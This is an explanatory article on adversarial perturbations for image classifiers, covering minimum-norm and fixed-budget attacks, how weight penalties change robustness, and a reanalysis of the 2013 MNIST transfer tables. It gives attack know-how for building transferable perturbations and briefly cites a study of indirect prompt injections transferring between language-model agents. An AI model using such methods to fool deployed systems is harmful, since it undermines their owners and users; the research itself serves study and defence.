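# Regularisation strength, minimum adversarial perturbations, and their transfer between networks

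## Adversarial perturbations, weight penalties and transfer

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. A person will usually not notice the change in a photograph, but the model's label changes. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for the altered input. The definition has changed little since. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes adversarial examples as modified inputs that stay similar to the original by some distance measure but change the model's prediction.

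Some models are harder to fool than others, meaning that the smallest input change that fools them is larger. A change built against one model also often fools a second model that the attacker did not use. Both effects depend on how the models were trained, in particular on the weight penalty, a training term that discourages large weights. In 2013 experiments on simple digit classifiers, a larger penalty went with larger minimum changes, and changes built against the classifiers with larger penalties fooled other models more often. It is much less clear whether either pattern holds more widely.

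### The smallest change that alters the answer

An image can be written as a list of pixel intensities. For example, a 28 by 28 greyscale image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A perturbation r is another list of the same length, which the attacker adds to the image pixel by pixel. Its L2 norm, written ‖r‖, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. L2 is the default from here on.

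*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines a classifier's robustness at an input x as the minimum perturbation norm, which is the length of the shortest r for which x + r gets a different label from x. Szegedy and colleagues used a slightly narrower version, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance and the altered pixels must stay between 0 and 1.

For a linear classifier with two classes there is an exact formula. Such a classifier computes a score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and answers according to the score's sign. The boundary between the two answers is the flat surface on which the score is zero. To reach it, a perturbation has to cancel the score:

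w·r = −(w·x + b)

The product w·r can never exceed ‖w‖ ‖r‖ in size, and it gets that large only when r points along w or directly against it. So ‖r‖ must be at least

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

and the perturbation r = −(w·x + b) w / ‖w‖² has exactly that length. This is the school formula for the distance from a point to a plane. (Strictly, r lands on the boundary, and an arbitrarily small extra push gets across.)

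For a two-pixel image x = (0.9, 0.8), with w = (3, 4) and b = −3.9, the score is 2.7 + 3.2 − 3.9 = 2. Since ‖w‖ = 5, the minimum perturbation norm is 2/5 = 0.4. The perturbation is (−0.24, −0.32), which moves the image to (0.66, 0.48), where the score is 1.98 + 1.92 − 3.9 = 0.

With more than two classes, a linear classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest. The boundary between the predicted class and any other class is again flat, and its distance from the input is the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between the two weight vectors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute this distance for every other class and take the smallest. A softmax classifier without hidden layers is also linear in this sense, because converting the scores to probabilities does not change which class scores highest.

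### What a weight penalty does

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs disagree with the correct labels. A weight penalty adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to that loss. A larger λ gives smaller weights but a worse fit to the training data.

Small weights do not by themselves put the boundary further away. Although ‖w‖ is in the denominator of the distance formula, scaling w and b together scales the score in the numerator by the same factor. Doubling both in the example above raises the score to 4 and ‖w‖ to 10, so the distance is still 0.4. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) points out that the length of the weight vector matters only because it sets the scale of the loss during training.

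That scale affects how much each training point influences the boundary. A common loss for a training point is log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the point's score, counted as positive when the answer is right. A point with s = 5 contributes 0.007. If all the weights shrink tenfold, the same point has s = 0.5 and contributes 0.47. With large weights, most of the loss comes from the few points near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and fitting them largely decides where the boundary goes. With small weights, every point still has some influence. A penalty can therefore turn or shift the boundary, which is the only way it can change the minimum perturbation norm of a linear classifier.

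The penalty is also called L2 regularisation or weight decay. The second name comes from plain gradient descent, where the penalty multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one at each step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) proves that adding the penalty to the loss is equivalent to decaying the weights directly for standard stochastic gradient descent, once the strength is rescaled by the learning rate. The equivalence fails for Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient by its past size. Under Adam, a penalty in the loss shrinks weights with large gradients less than direct decay would. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) lists gradient descent with momentum as another exception. A "weight decay of 0.01" can therefore mean different things in different papers. According to *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025), recent analyses suggest that weight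 decay in contemporary networks serves more to speed up and stabilise training than to regularise explicitly. The ambiguity in the name doesn't affect the 2013 digit experiment, because the penalty there was an explicit term in the loss.

### Three symbols for regularisation strength

The studies that bear on the subject use three symbols for the strength of the penalty, and one of them runs backwards.

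| Symbol | Usual home | What training minimises | Stronger regularisation means |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | neural networks, softmax classifiers | loss + λ × sum of squared weights | larger λ |
| α | ridge models | squared error + α‖w‖² | larger α |
| C | support vector machines (SVMs) | ½‖w‖² + C × total margin violation | smaller C |

An SVM is a classifier trained to minimise a weight penalty, which favours a wide empty margin on both sides of the boundary, plus a loss for training points that violate the margin. C multiplies the loss, so a small C lets the penalty dominate. *Support Vector Machines*, part of the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, therefore calls C an inverse regularisation parameter. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) sweeps C from 0.00001 to 10, which takes it from the strongest regularisation to the weakest.

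Dividing the SVM objective by C turns the penalty into ‖w‖²/(2C), which is why α in scikit-learn's *Ridge* corresponds to 1/(2C). The library's SVM page instead gives C = 1/α for ridge regression, and adds that the exact equivalence depends on the objective. The factor of two does not matter when the only question is which of two models has the stronger penalty. Values of λ cannot always be compared directly between papers either. Szegedy and colleagues divide the sum of squared weights in each layer by the number of units in that layer, so their λ = 1 gives a different penalty from λ = 1 in a paper that omits the division.

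Some papers use the term "complexity" instead, meaning a model's capacity to fit its training data, which falls as regularisation increases. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, train a high-complexity and a low-complexity version of each kind of model: SVMs with C = 100 and C = 0.01, ridge classifiers with α = 1 and α = 10, and small neural networks with weight decay of 0 and 0.01. They warn that complexity is comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm, so it can't be used to rank an SVM against a neural network.

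### Estimating the minimum in a neural network

The decision boundary of a neural network is curved, and no formula gives the distance to it. Researchers search for a short perturbation that changes the network's classification and use its length as an estimate of that distance.

Szegedy and colleagues searched with a penalty method. They looked for the r that minimises

c|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where l is the wrong label they wanted and the pixels of x + r had to stay between 0 and 1. The first term charges for size. The second falls as the network moves towards answering l. If c is very large, any change costs too much and the search leaves the image nearly alone. If c is very small, the search finds an image that the network confidently labels l, but one further away than it needed to be. The useful value lies in between, where the perturbation only just works, so they repeated the search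 for different values of c. (Their text asks for the minimum c that succeeds. With c multiplying the size term, it is the largest successful c that gives the shortest perturbation.) Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, restate the method with the squared distance and suggest bisection for c: try a value, then halve the remaining interval according to whether the attack succeeded.

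For each value of c, a standard optimiser called L-BFGS performed the minimisation. The whole procedure is exact when the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest level. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the optimiser can stop at a low point that isn't the lowest.

DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, reuses the point-to-plane formula. At the current image it replaces the network by its best linear approximation, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new position until the label changes. In one dimension this is Newton's method for finding a root. Suppose the score is x² − 2 and the input is x = 2. The score there is 2 and its slope is 4, so the first step is −0.5 and leads to 1.5. The next two steps lead to about 1.417 and 1.4142, approaching √2 without crossing it. DeepFool therefore multiplies the final perturbation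 by 1.02 to carry the input across the boundary. With many classes, each step goes to the nearest linearised boundary.

DeepFool is a greedy algorithm and is not guaranteed to find the true minimum. It found smaller perturbations than the 2013 penalty method on all four networks in the DeepFool paper's comparison. On a small convolutional digit network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 20% of the image's length, against 25% for the penalty method, and each took about a tenth of a second instead of more than four seconds. On a fully connected digit network the gap in size was narrower, 11% against 12%.

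If a perturbation fools the network, the minimum adversarial perturbation is at most that long, but it may be shorter by an unknown amount. As Carlini and Wagner put it, attacks give an upper bound on robustness, and a weak attack gives a loose one. The reliability of these estimates matters most when comparing deep networks with different penalties.

Papers also report the estimates in different units. The 2013 tables give the root-mean-square (RMS) distortion, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixels. For 28 by 28 images that root is 28, so

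L2 norm = 28 × RMS distortion

and the 0.062 that Szegedy and colleagues report for their least penalised linear classifier is an L2 norm of about 1.74. Switching one pixel from fully off to fully on has an L2 norm of 1, and switching three has a norm of √3, or 1.73. The perturbation is thus about as long as three flipped pixels, though spread over the whole image. Carlini and Wagner loosely call the L2 distance "root-mean-square" as well, but their formula takes no mean, and their figures need no conversion. The DeepFool percentages are in a third unit, the perturbation's length relative to the image's.

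### Fixed budgets and transfer

Everything so far concerns minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that fools the network. In a fixed-budget attack, the attacker instead sets a limit ε on the norm and looks for the perturbation within that limit that raises the loss the most. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) divide gradient-based attacks into these two families and note that researchers score fixed-budget attacks by the share of inputs they fool at a given ε, and minimum-norm attacks by the mean or median length of the perturbation. The median length is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

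Fixed-budget attacks use the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If the loss were linear around the image, the best perturbation of length ε would be a single step of that length along the input gradient, and the loss would rise by ε times the gradient's length. Real losses are not linear, so Demontis and colleagues take many steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the image back whenever it exceeds the budget or the allowed range of pixel values.

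An attacker needs a model's weights to compute its input gradient. Without them, the attacker can train another model on similar data and compute perturbations against that model, which may also fool the original. The model used to compute the perturbations is the source model (many papers write "surrogate"), and the model the attacker then tries them on is the target model. The transfer rate is the share of perturbed inputs that the target model gets wrong.

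The choice between minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks matters a good deal for transfer. A minimum-norm perturbation stops just past the source model's boundary, so it fails to fool a target model whose boundary lies slightly further out in that direction. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Perturbations with Minimum Norm* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) gives this mismatch as part of the reason minimum-norm attacks transfer weakly. A fixed-budget attack continues past the boundary until it reaches the permitted length. Demontis and colleagues chose fixed-budget attacks for their transfer experiments because high-confidence errors are more likely to transfer. A fixed budget also keeps the permitted length the same across source models, whereas minimum-norm attacks produce longer perturbations for source models that are harder to fool.

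A raw transfer rate can overstate an attack's effect, because it also counts images the target model misclassifies without the attack. Suppose a target trained with a strong weight penalty gets 20 of 100 untouched images wrong, and 23 of the same 100 after the perturbation. The transfer rate is 23%, but the excess error, which subtracts the target's error rate on the untouched images, is only 3 percentage points.

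## The 2013 digit experiment and why its transfer runs one way

Szegedy and colleagues trained six classifiers on MNIST, searched for the smallest perturbations that fooled each one, and fed the altered images to the other five. This gave them the minimum distortion for each model and the transfer rates between models. Their paper was runner-up for ICLR's first Test of Time award in 2024.

Adversarial examples made on the heavily penalised models may transfer well largely because those models are harder to fool, so minimum-norm attacks on them produce longer perturbations.

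### Six models and their minimum distortions

Three of the six models are softmax classifiers that work directly on the pixels, without hidden layers. They differ only in their weight penalty λ, which is 0.0001, 0.01 or 1. Szegedy and colleagues considered λ = 1 extremely high and included it to see whether adversarial examples would still exist.

Two more are small neural networks with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. The 100-100-10 network has 100 units in each hidden layer, and the 200-200-10 network has 200. Both have 10 outputs. The sixth model is a softmax classifier on top of an autoencoder, a layer of 400 units already trained to reconstruct its input. That layer stayed fixed while the classifier was trained.

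| Model | λ | Training error | Test error | Minimum RMS distortion | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.74 |
| Softmax | 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.80 |
| Softmax | 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 3.92 |
| 100-100-10 | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ by layer | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.62 |
| 200-200-10 | 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ by layer | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.82 |
| Autoencoder + softmax | 10⁻⁶ | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.41 |

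Only the softmax rows isolate the effect of the penalty. Multiplying λ by ten thousand a little more than doubles the minimum distortion. The model with the largest λ is the hardest to fool, but it misclassifies 20% of unmodified test digits, compared with 7.4% for the model with the smallest λ. The three networks are far more accurate than any of the softmax models, but two of them are about as easy to fool as the least penalised softmax model.

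The distortions of the softmax models are probably close to the true minimum, because their loss is convex in the pixels. The networks' figures are less certain. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, recreated the experiment with the same kind of search and got a mean distortion of 0.089 for the 200-200-10 network, more than a third above the 2013 figure of 0.065. That difference of 0.024 is larger than the difference between the two sigmoid networks in the table.

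### Who fools whom

In the transfer table, each row except the last is a source model, and each column is a target model. The entries in those rows are the percentages of perturbed training images that the target misclassifies. The last row repeats the training errors above, which are each target's error on the unperturbed images.

| Source | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 1 | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder | RMS distortion |
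|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, λ = 0.0001 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Softmax, λ = 0.01 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.10 |
| Softmax, λ = 1 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| 100-100-10 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| 200-200-10 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |
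| Gaussian noise | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| No perturbation | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |

The raw rates flatter some of the attacks. Perturbations built against the λ = 0.0001 model fool the λ = 1 model 22.7% of the time, which looks like modest transfer until one notices that the λ = 1 model gets 21.2% of the training images wrong anyway. The excess error is 1.5 percentage points. In the opposite direction the rate is 71.9% against a baseline of 6.7%, an excess of 65.2 points. Here are the excess errors for all three softmax models, in percentage points:

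| Source | Target λ = 0.0001 | Target λ = 0.01 | Target λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.0001 | – | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| λ = 0.01 | 80.4 | – | 14.0 |
| λ = 1 | 65.2 | 66.2 | – |

Transfer from a more penalised model to a less penalised one is strong in every case. It is weak in the other direction, and almost absent when the source is the λ = 0.0001 model.

The small entries may be unreliable. Nearly every rate in the full table is a multiple of 1/256 after rounding (22.7% is 58/256 and 71.9% is 184/256), so Szegedy and colleagues probably tested transfer on about 256 images rather than all 60,000. With 256 images, a rate of 22.7% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so an excess of 1.5 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

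The baseline is also uncertain. With Gaussian noise of RMS 0.1, the λ = 1 model has an error of 18.3%, lower than its error on the clean training set. Noise rarely improves a classifier's accuracy, so the tested images were probably a little easier than average. Using 18.3% as the baseline would raise the excess from 1.5 to 4.4 points, still far below 65.

Current practice avoids the problem by excluding images that the target model already misclassifies. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) compared 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces this way. It measured all 3,540 ordered pairs separately, since an attack from one detector to another may succeed when the reverse attack fails. The 2013 figures can be roughly converted to this measure by assuming that every image the target already misclassified stayed misclassified when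 perturbed. Among the images the target had classified correctly, perturbations made for the λ = 0.0001 model then fooled the λ = 1 model about 2% of the time, and those made for the λ = 1 model fooled the λ = 0.0001 model about 70% of the time.

The λ = 1 examples also fool the neural networks, which make no errors on the training set. The 100-100-10 network misclassifies 48.1% of them. Gaussian noise of RMS 0.3, more than twice as large as the adversarial perturbations, fools it only 5% of the time.

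The reason is that noise spreads its length over all 784 pixel directions. Noise of RMS 0.3 has an L2 norm of about 8.4, but its component along any one fixed direction is typically only about 0.3, and the network's boundary lies 1.62 away on average. The λ = 1 examples have an L2 norm of only 3.92, but they must spend a good part of it moving towards the network's boundary. A set of 2014 reading-group slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, drew the same lesson from the noise comparison, that structure matters as well as size, and suggested trying the experiment on a support vector machine. (The slides give the noise in one of the paper's pictures, where a classifier still gets 51% right, as RMS 0.1. The paper's caption has 1, which must be correct, because noise of 0.1 hardly affects any model in the table.)

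### Why a minimum perturbation transfers in one direction at most

Szegedy and colleagues did not discuss the asymmetry in their table. Much of it follows from the distance formula for linear classifiers.

Suppose two linear classifiers with two classes, A and B, both label an input x correctly. Let d_A and d_B be the distances from x to their boundaries. Let n_A and n_B be vectors of length 1 perpendicular to the boundaries, each pointing towards the side where x lies, and let θ be the angle between them. The smallest perturbation that brings x to A's boundary is

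r = −d_A n_A

This also moves x relative to B's boundary, by r·n_B = −d_A cos θ. The distance left between x and B's boundary is therefore

d_B − d_A cos θ

and B gives the wrong answer only if this is negative. So the perturbation transfers from A to B only if

d_A cos θ > d_B

By the same argument, the smallest perturbation against B transfers to A only if d_B cos θ > d_A. A cosine is never larger than 1, so transfer from A to B requires d_A > d_B, and transfer from B to A requires d_B > d_A. Both can't be true of the same input. At any one input, then, minimum-norm perturbations transfer in one direction at most, from the model that is harder to fool there to the one that is easier to fool. If the angle is large they may not transfer at all. (The small extra push across the boundary matters only when the two boundaries almost coincide.)

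For example, suppose a two-pixel input is x = (4, −1.5), ignoring the limits on pixel values, and both models' boundaries pass through the origin. The strongly penalised model's boundary has the normal (1, 0), and the weakly penalised model's has (0.6, 0.8). The input is 4 from the first boundary and 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 from the second. The angle θ between the normals has cos θ = 0.6.

The minimum perturbation against the strong model is (−4, 0), which moves the input to (0, −1.5). The weak model's score there is −1.2, so it misclassifies the input too. This agrees with the condition, since 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 is more than 1.2. The minimum perturbation against the weak model is (−0.72, −0.96), which moves the input to (3.28, −2.46). The strong model's score there is 3.28, so it still classifies the input correctly. The condition is not met in this direction, since 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 is less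 than 4.

Something similar probably happened in the 2013 experiment. The λ = 0.0001 examples have an average distortion of 0.062, and the boundary of the λ = 1 model is 0.14 away on average. If every image had these average values, the λ = 0.0001 examples would be too small to cross the λ = 1 boundary, whatever the angle between the two models. In the opposite direction, examples would transfer if the cosine of that angle exceeded 0.062/0.14, or 0.44.

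The fit is only illustrative, because the 2013 models have ten classes, which put several boundaries around each image, and because the table averages over images at very different distances from those boundaries. For example, the λ = 0.01 perturbations, with a length of 0.1, are too short to cover the average distance to the λ = 1 boundary. They still produce an excess error of 14 points on that model, presumably from images that lie close to its boundary.

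In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues moved each MNIST image along an adversarial direction chosen for one model, the source, and measured how far it went before the source and a second model each changed their answer. For two ordinary neural networks, the source's boundary was at an average L2 distance of 1.64, and the gap between the two models' boundaries averaged 0.32. An attack about 20% longer than the minimum would cover that average gap. A minimum-norm perturbation transfers only if the image reaches the second model's boundary first, but the reported gap is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which boundary came first.

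### Direction matters as well as length

Transfer depends on more than the length of the perturbation. The λ = 1 model's examples fool the λ = 0.0001 model 71.9% of the time, while the λ = 0.01 model's examples, which have shorter perturbations, fool it 87.1% of the time. In the two-class picture, a shorter perturbation can do better than a longer one only if it points more directly at the target's boundary. That would make sense if the boundary turns as λ grows and the λ = 0.01 model's boundary is still at a fairly small angle to the λ = 0.0001 model's.

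The autoencoder is another exception. Its adversarial perturbations are about 50% larger than those of the 100-100-10 network (0.086 against 0.058), but both sets of examples fool the 200-200-10 network 6.6% of the time.

In a third case, the asymmetry is harder to explain by distortion length, because the 100-100-10 network and the λ = 0.0001 linear model are about equally easy to fool, with distortions of 0.058 and 0.062. The network's examples have an excess error of 22.2 points on the linear model, but the linear model's examples fool the network only 2% of the time. Part of the reason may be that the linear model gets 6.7% of the training images wrong, while the network gets them all right. The linear model probably also has many other images close to its boundary, which even a perturbation in a poorly chosen direction could push across.

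The shape of the boundary may also help explain why transfer runs one way. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved a related asymmetry for a restricted class of two-layer networks. They constructed a direction that fools every network in that class that classifies the training data correctly, and showed that it also transfers to linear classifiers. The corresponding direction for linear classifiers need not fool the networks. The theorem fits the pattern in the table, but it does not cover the sigmoid networks of 2013 because its networks use rectified units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave other inputs unchanged.

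Charles and colleagues also asked when two linear classifiers share a fooling direction at all. If cos θ is zero or negative, moving straight towards A's boundary never brings the input closer to B's, however far it moves, and two classifiers can both fit the training data and still be related in this way. There is one safe choice of source. When some linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, the one with the widest margin has a weight vector of the form

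w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the yᵢ their labels, written as +1 or −1. Let w and b be the weights and constant of any other linear classifier that gets all the training data right. Then

w·w* = Σ αᵢ yᵢ (w·xᵢ + b)

Adding the constant b to each term leaves the sum unchanged because the αᵢ yᵢ add up to zero. Every yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is positive because the classifier is right about every training point, and at least one αᵢ is positive. The sum is therefore positive, and so is the cosine between w and w*. So a long enough step along w*, in the direction that lowers the correct score, makes every such classifier misclassify the input. The theorem guarantees transfer at some step length, but that length can be well above the source model's minimum.

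### The same comparison at equal budgets

A fixed-budget attack removes the difference in length. If the attacker moves x by ε straight towards A's boundary, the perturbation is −ε n_A, and it fools B if

ε cos θ > d_B

The result does not depend on the distance to A's boundary. In the two-pixel example, the attack built on the strong model fools the weak one when ε exceeds 1.2/0.6 = 2. The attack built on the weak model fools the strong one only when ε exceeds 4/0.6, or about 6.7. At ε = 4, this second attack moves the input to (1.6, −4.7), which the strong model still classifies correctly.

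So for any budget between 2 and 6.7, the transfer still runs one way. The cosine is the same in both directions, so the asymmetry now comes entirely from the strong model being the harder target and doesn't suggest that it is the better source. Comparing two sources requires testing both on the same third model with perturbations of the same length. In the linear case, only each source's angle to that third model then matters. For neural networks, the counterpart of the cosine of that angle is gradient alignment. The 2013 transfer table doesn't allow this comparison between penalties, because a larger λ always came with longer perturbations.

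Larger networks can be very asymmetric at equal budgets. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, attacked classifiers of photographs using only images that all of their models got right, and let every pixel change by at most 15 of its 255 intensity steps. In their table, examples built on a network called DenseNet-121 fooled another called VGG-13 58.7% of the time. The reverse rate was 15.9%. (Their text gives 19.1% for the reverse, but that is the table's figure for a single-step attack, and the other two rates come from a multi-step one.)

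Wu and colleagues concluded that similar decision boundaries can't fully explain transfer, because similarity is symmetric and so can't account for differences between the two directions. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) replied that the boundaries do explain transfer if one looks at individual examples rather than overall similarity. A perturbed input x′ transfers exactly when the target also has a boundary between x and x′. The linear case supports this, because the angle between two boundaries is the same whichever model is the source, but their distances from x can be very different.

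*Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) makes much the same point with gradients. If two models are equally confident about an image, the same small step lowers the score more in the model with the longer input gradient. In a linear model, a longer gradient at the same score means the image is closer to the boundary.

More recent experiments also find that transfer depends on direction. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) reports that, among models that compare satellite or aerial images over time, good sources of attacks are not always easy targets. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compares ordinary image classifiers with adversarially trained ones, which learned from adversarial examples. At a single fixed budget, attacks from the adversarially trained models cut the accuracy of ordinary ones to 26.58%,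 while attacks from ordinary models did little to the adversarially trained ones. The distance to the target's boundary could explain this difference, but not why adversarially trained models fooled one another even more effectively, although such models are hard to attack directly. Those models presumably share fooling directions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a loose parallel in language-model agents, where attacks that work on robust models transfer most widely.

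### Different training images and longer perturbations

All the models in the 2013 transfer table learned from the same images, which might have been the only reason they shared weaknesses. To check this, Szegedy and colleagues divided the 60,000 training images into two halves and trained three sigmoid networks. Networks 1a and 1b used the first half, and network 2 used the second. Networks 1a and 2 have the same 100-100-10 design, while 1b has hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. All three have test errors of 2% to 2.1% and minimum distortions of about 0.06.

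This time the authors perturbed test images, which none of the networks had seen in training. They first used the minimum perturbations, then scaled each one up to an RMS distortion of 0.1, so the second comparison uses perturbations of equal size.

| Source → target | Training halves | Error at minimum distortion | Error at RMS 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a → 1b | same | 26.2% | 98% |
| 1b → 1a | same | 6.25% | 96% |
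| 1a → 2 | different | 5.9% | 43% |
| 2 → 1a | different | 8.2% | 27% |
| 1b → 2 | different | 5.1% | 22% |
| 2 → 1b | different | 8.2% | 50% |
| Gaussian noise of the same size | – | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

Minimum-distortion perturbations transfer little between networks trained on different halves of the training data. Network 2 misclassifies 5.9% of the images built against network 1a, only 3.8 points above its error on untouched test images. Lengthening the same perturbations raises the rate to 43%, while noise as large as the lengthened perturbations gives an error of 2.7%. Most of the perturbations that succeed only after lengthening must already have pointed towards network 2's boundary but been too short to reach it.

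Transfer rates between networks 1a and 1b are 26.2% and 6.25% with minimum perturbations, but nearly equal, at 98% and 96%, when both directions use the same budget of RMS 0.1. Between networks 1b and 2, the same change widens the gap, from 5.1% and 8.2% to 22% and 50%, although their minimum distortions are almost identical (0.059 and 0.058). Two linear classifiers with equal distances would transfer equally well in both directions at any budget, so the linear condition can't explain this pair. The cause may be the networks' curved boundaries, or differences between images that are lost in the averages.

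Later attacks deliberately use longer perturbations to improve transfer. Carlini and Wagner added a parameter, κ, that sets how far the source model's score for the wrong class must exceed its score for any other class, and raised it to make examples that transfer better. *TREND* (2020) found that this attack transferred poorly with κ = 0 and better with larger values, which also made the perturbations longer.

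There are two slips in the 2013 account of the lengthened perturbations. The text describes the change from 0.06 to 0.1 as a magnification of 40%, but it is about 67%. (The difference is 40% of the larger number.) The printed formula is also wrong. It gives the lengthened image as

x + 0.1 (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖

This perturbation has an L2 norm of 0.1, which for 784 pixels is an RMS distortion of 0.0036, far smaller than the perturbation it is supposed to lengthen. The formula needs an extra factor of √784, or 28. The reported error rates of up to 98% make sense only if the experiment itself used the larger perturbation.

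Szegedy and colleagues did not explain the transfer. They calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of a larger network could stretch a small perturbation, but noted that such bounds don't explain why the same examples fool models with other settings or other training data. They also saw a possible use for the examples in training. In a preliminary test, a 100-100-10 network that kept receiving fresh adversarial examples reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size with weight decay alone.

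Their main conclusion was that adversarial examples are "somewhat universal", meaning that they are not solely the result of one model overfitting or of one choice of training images. The best evidence for this comes from the networks trained on different halves of the data, mostly from the tests with lengthened perturbations, although both halves came from the same collection of digits.

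## The view that weak regularisation brings the boundary close to the data

The softmax classifiers of 2013 became harder to fool as λ grew. One explanation is that training with a weak penalty tilts the decision boundary to fit noisy images, which brings it close to the data, so that small perturbations can fool the classifier. Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed this account in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, as an alternative to the idea that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to make a model vulnerable. They then analysed the effect of the weight penalty in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018). A short derivation and some clear experiments make the case strong for linear classifiers, but there is much less evidence for neural networks.

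### What training optimises when the penalty is weak or strong

Since the penalty changes how much each training image influences the boundary, Tanay and Griffin asked what happens at the two extremes.

Let d(x) be the signed distance from an image x to the boundary, and let y be its label, written as +1 or −1, so that y d(x) is positive when the classifier is right. The score is ‖w‖ times the distance, and the loss for one training image is

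f(‖w‖ × y d(x))

For logistic regression, f(s) is log(1 + e^(−s)). For an SVM it is the hinge loss, max(1 − s, 0).

With a very weak penalty, ‖w‖ grows large, and nearly all of the loss comes from misclassified images, each contributing about ‖w‖ times its distance on the wrong side of the boundary. Training then minimises the total of those distances, which is close to minimising the number of training errors. If the classes can be separated perfectly, many boundaries bring the total to zero, and an SVM picks the one with the widest margin. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (Carmichael and Marron, 2017) shows that for separable data the SVM reaches exactly this boundary at a finite value of C. The margin depends only on the images nearest the boundary, so the boundary with the widest margin can still be close to the average image.

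With a very strong penalty, ‖w‖ is small and every score is close to zero, where both losses are nearly straight lines:

f ≈ α − β ‖w‖ y d(x)

Here α = β = 1 for the hinge loss, and α = ln 2 and β = ½ for logistic regression. An extra unit of distance now lowers the loss by the same amount for every image, including images that are already far on the correct side of the boundary. Training therefore maximises the mean of y d(x) over the training set. For a linear classifier, this is the average minimum perturbation norm, with the norm counted as negative for misclassified images.

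### The mean distance depends on one angle

Suppose the two classes, I and J, have equally many images, with class means i and j. Let ŵ = w/‖w‖ and b′ = b/‖w‖, so that d(x) = ŵ·x + b′. For images in J, the label is +1, and averaging y d(x) gives ŵ·j + b′. For images in I, the label is −1, and the average is −(ŵ·i + b′). The mean over both classes is

½ [(ŵ·j + b′) − (ŵ·i + b′)] = ½ ŵ·(j − i)

Since ŵ has length 1, the product on the right is the length of j − i times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

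mean distance = ½ ‖j − i‖ cos θ

The tilting angle θ is the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the class means. If the class means are 10 apart, the average distance to the boundary is 5 when θ is zero, 2.5 at 60 degrees and 0.87 at 80 degrees.

The best angle, θ = 0, is that of the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose mean is closer, so its weight vector lies along the line between the means. Carmichael and Marron prove that, for classes of equal size, an SVM's weight vector points in exactly this direction once C falls below a threshold that depends on the spread of the data.

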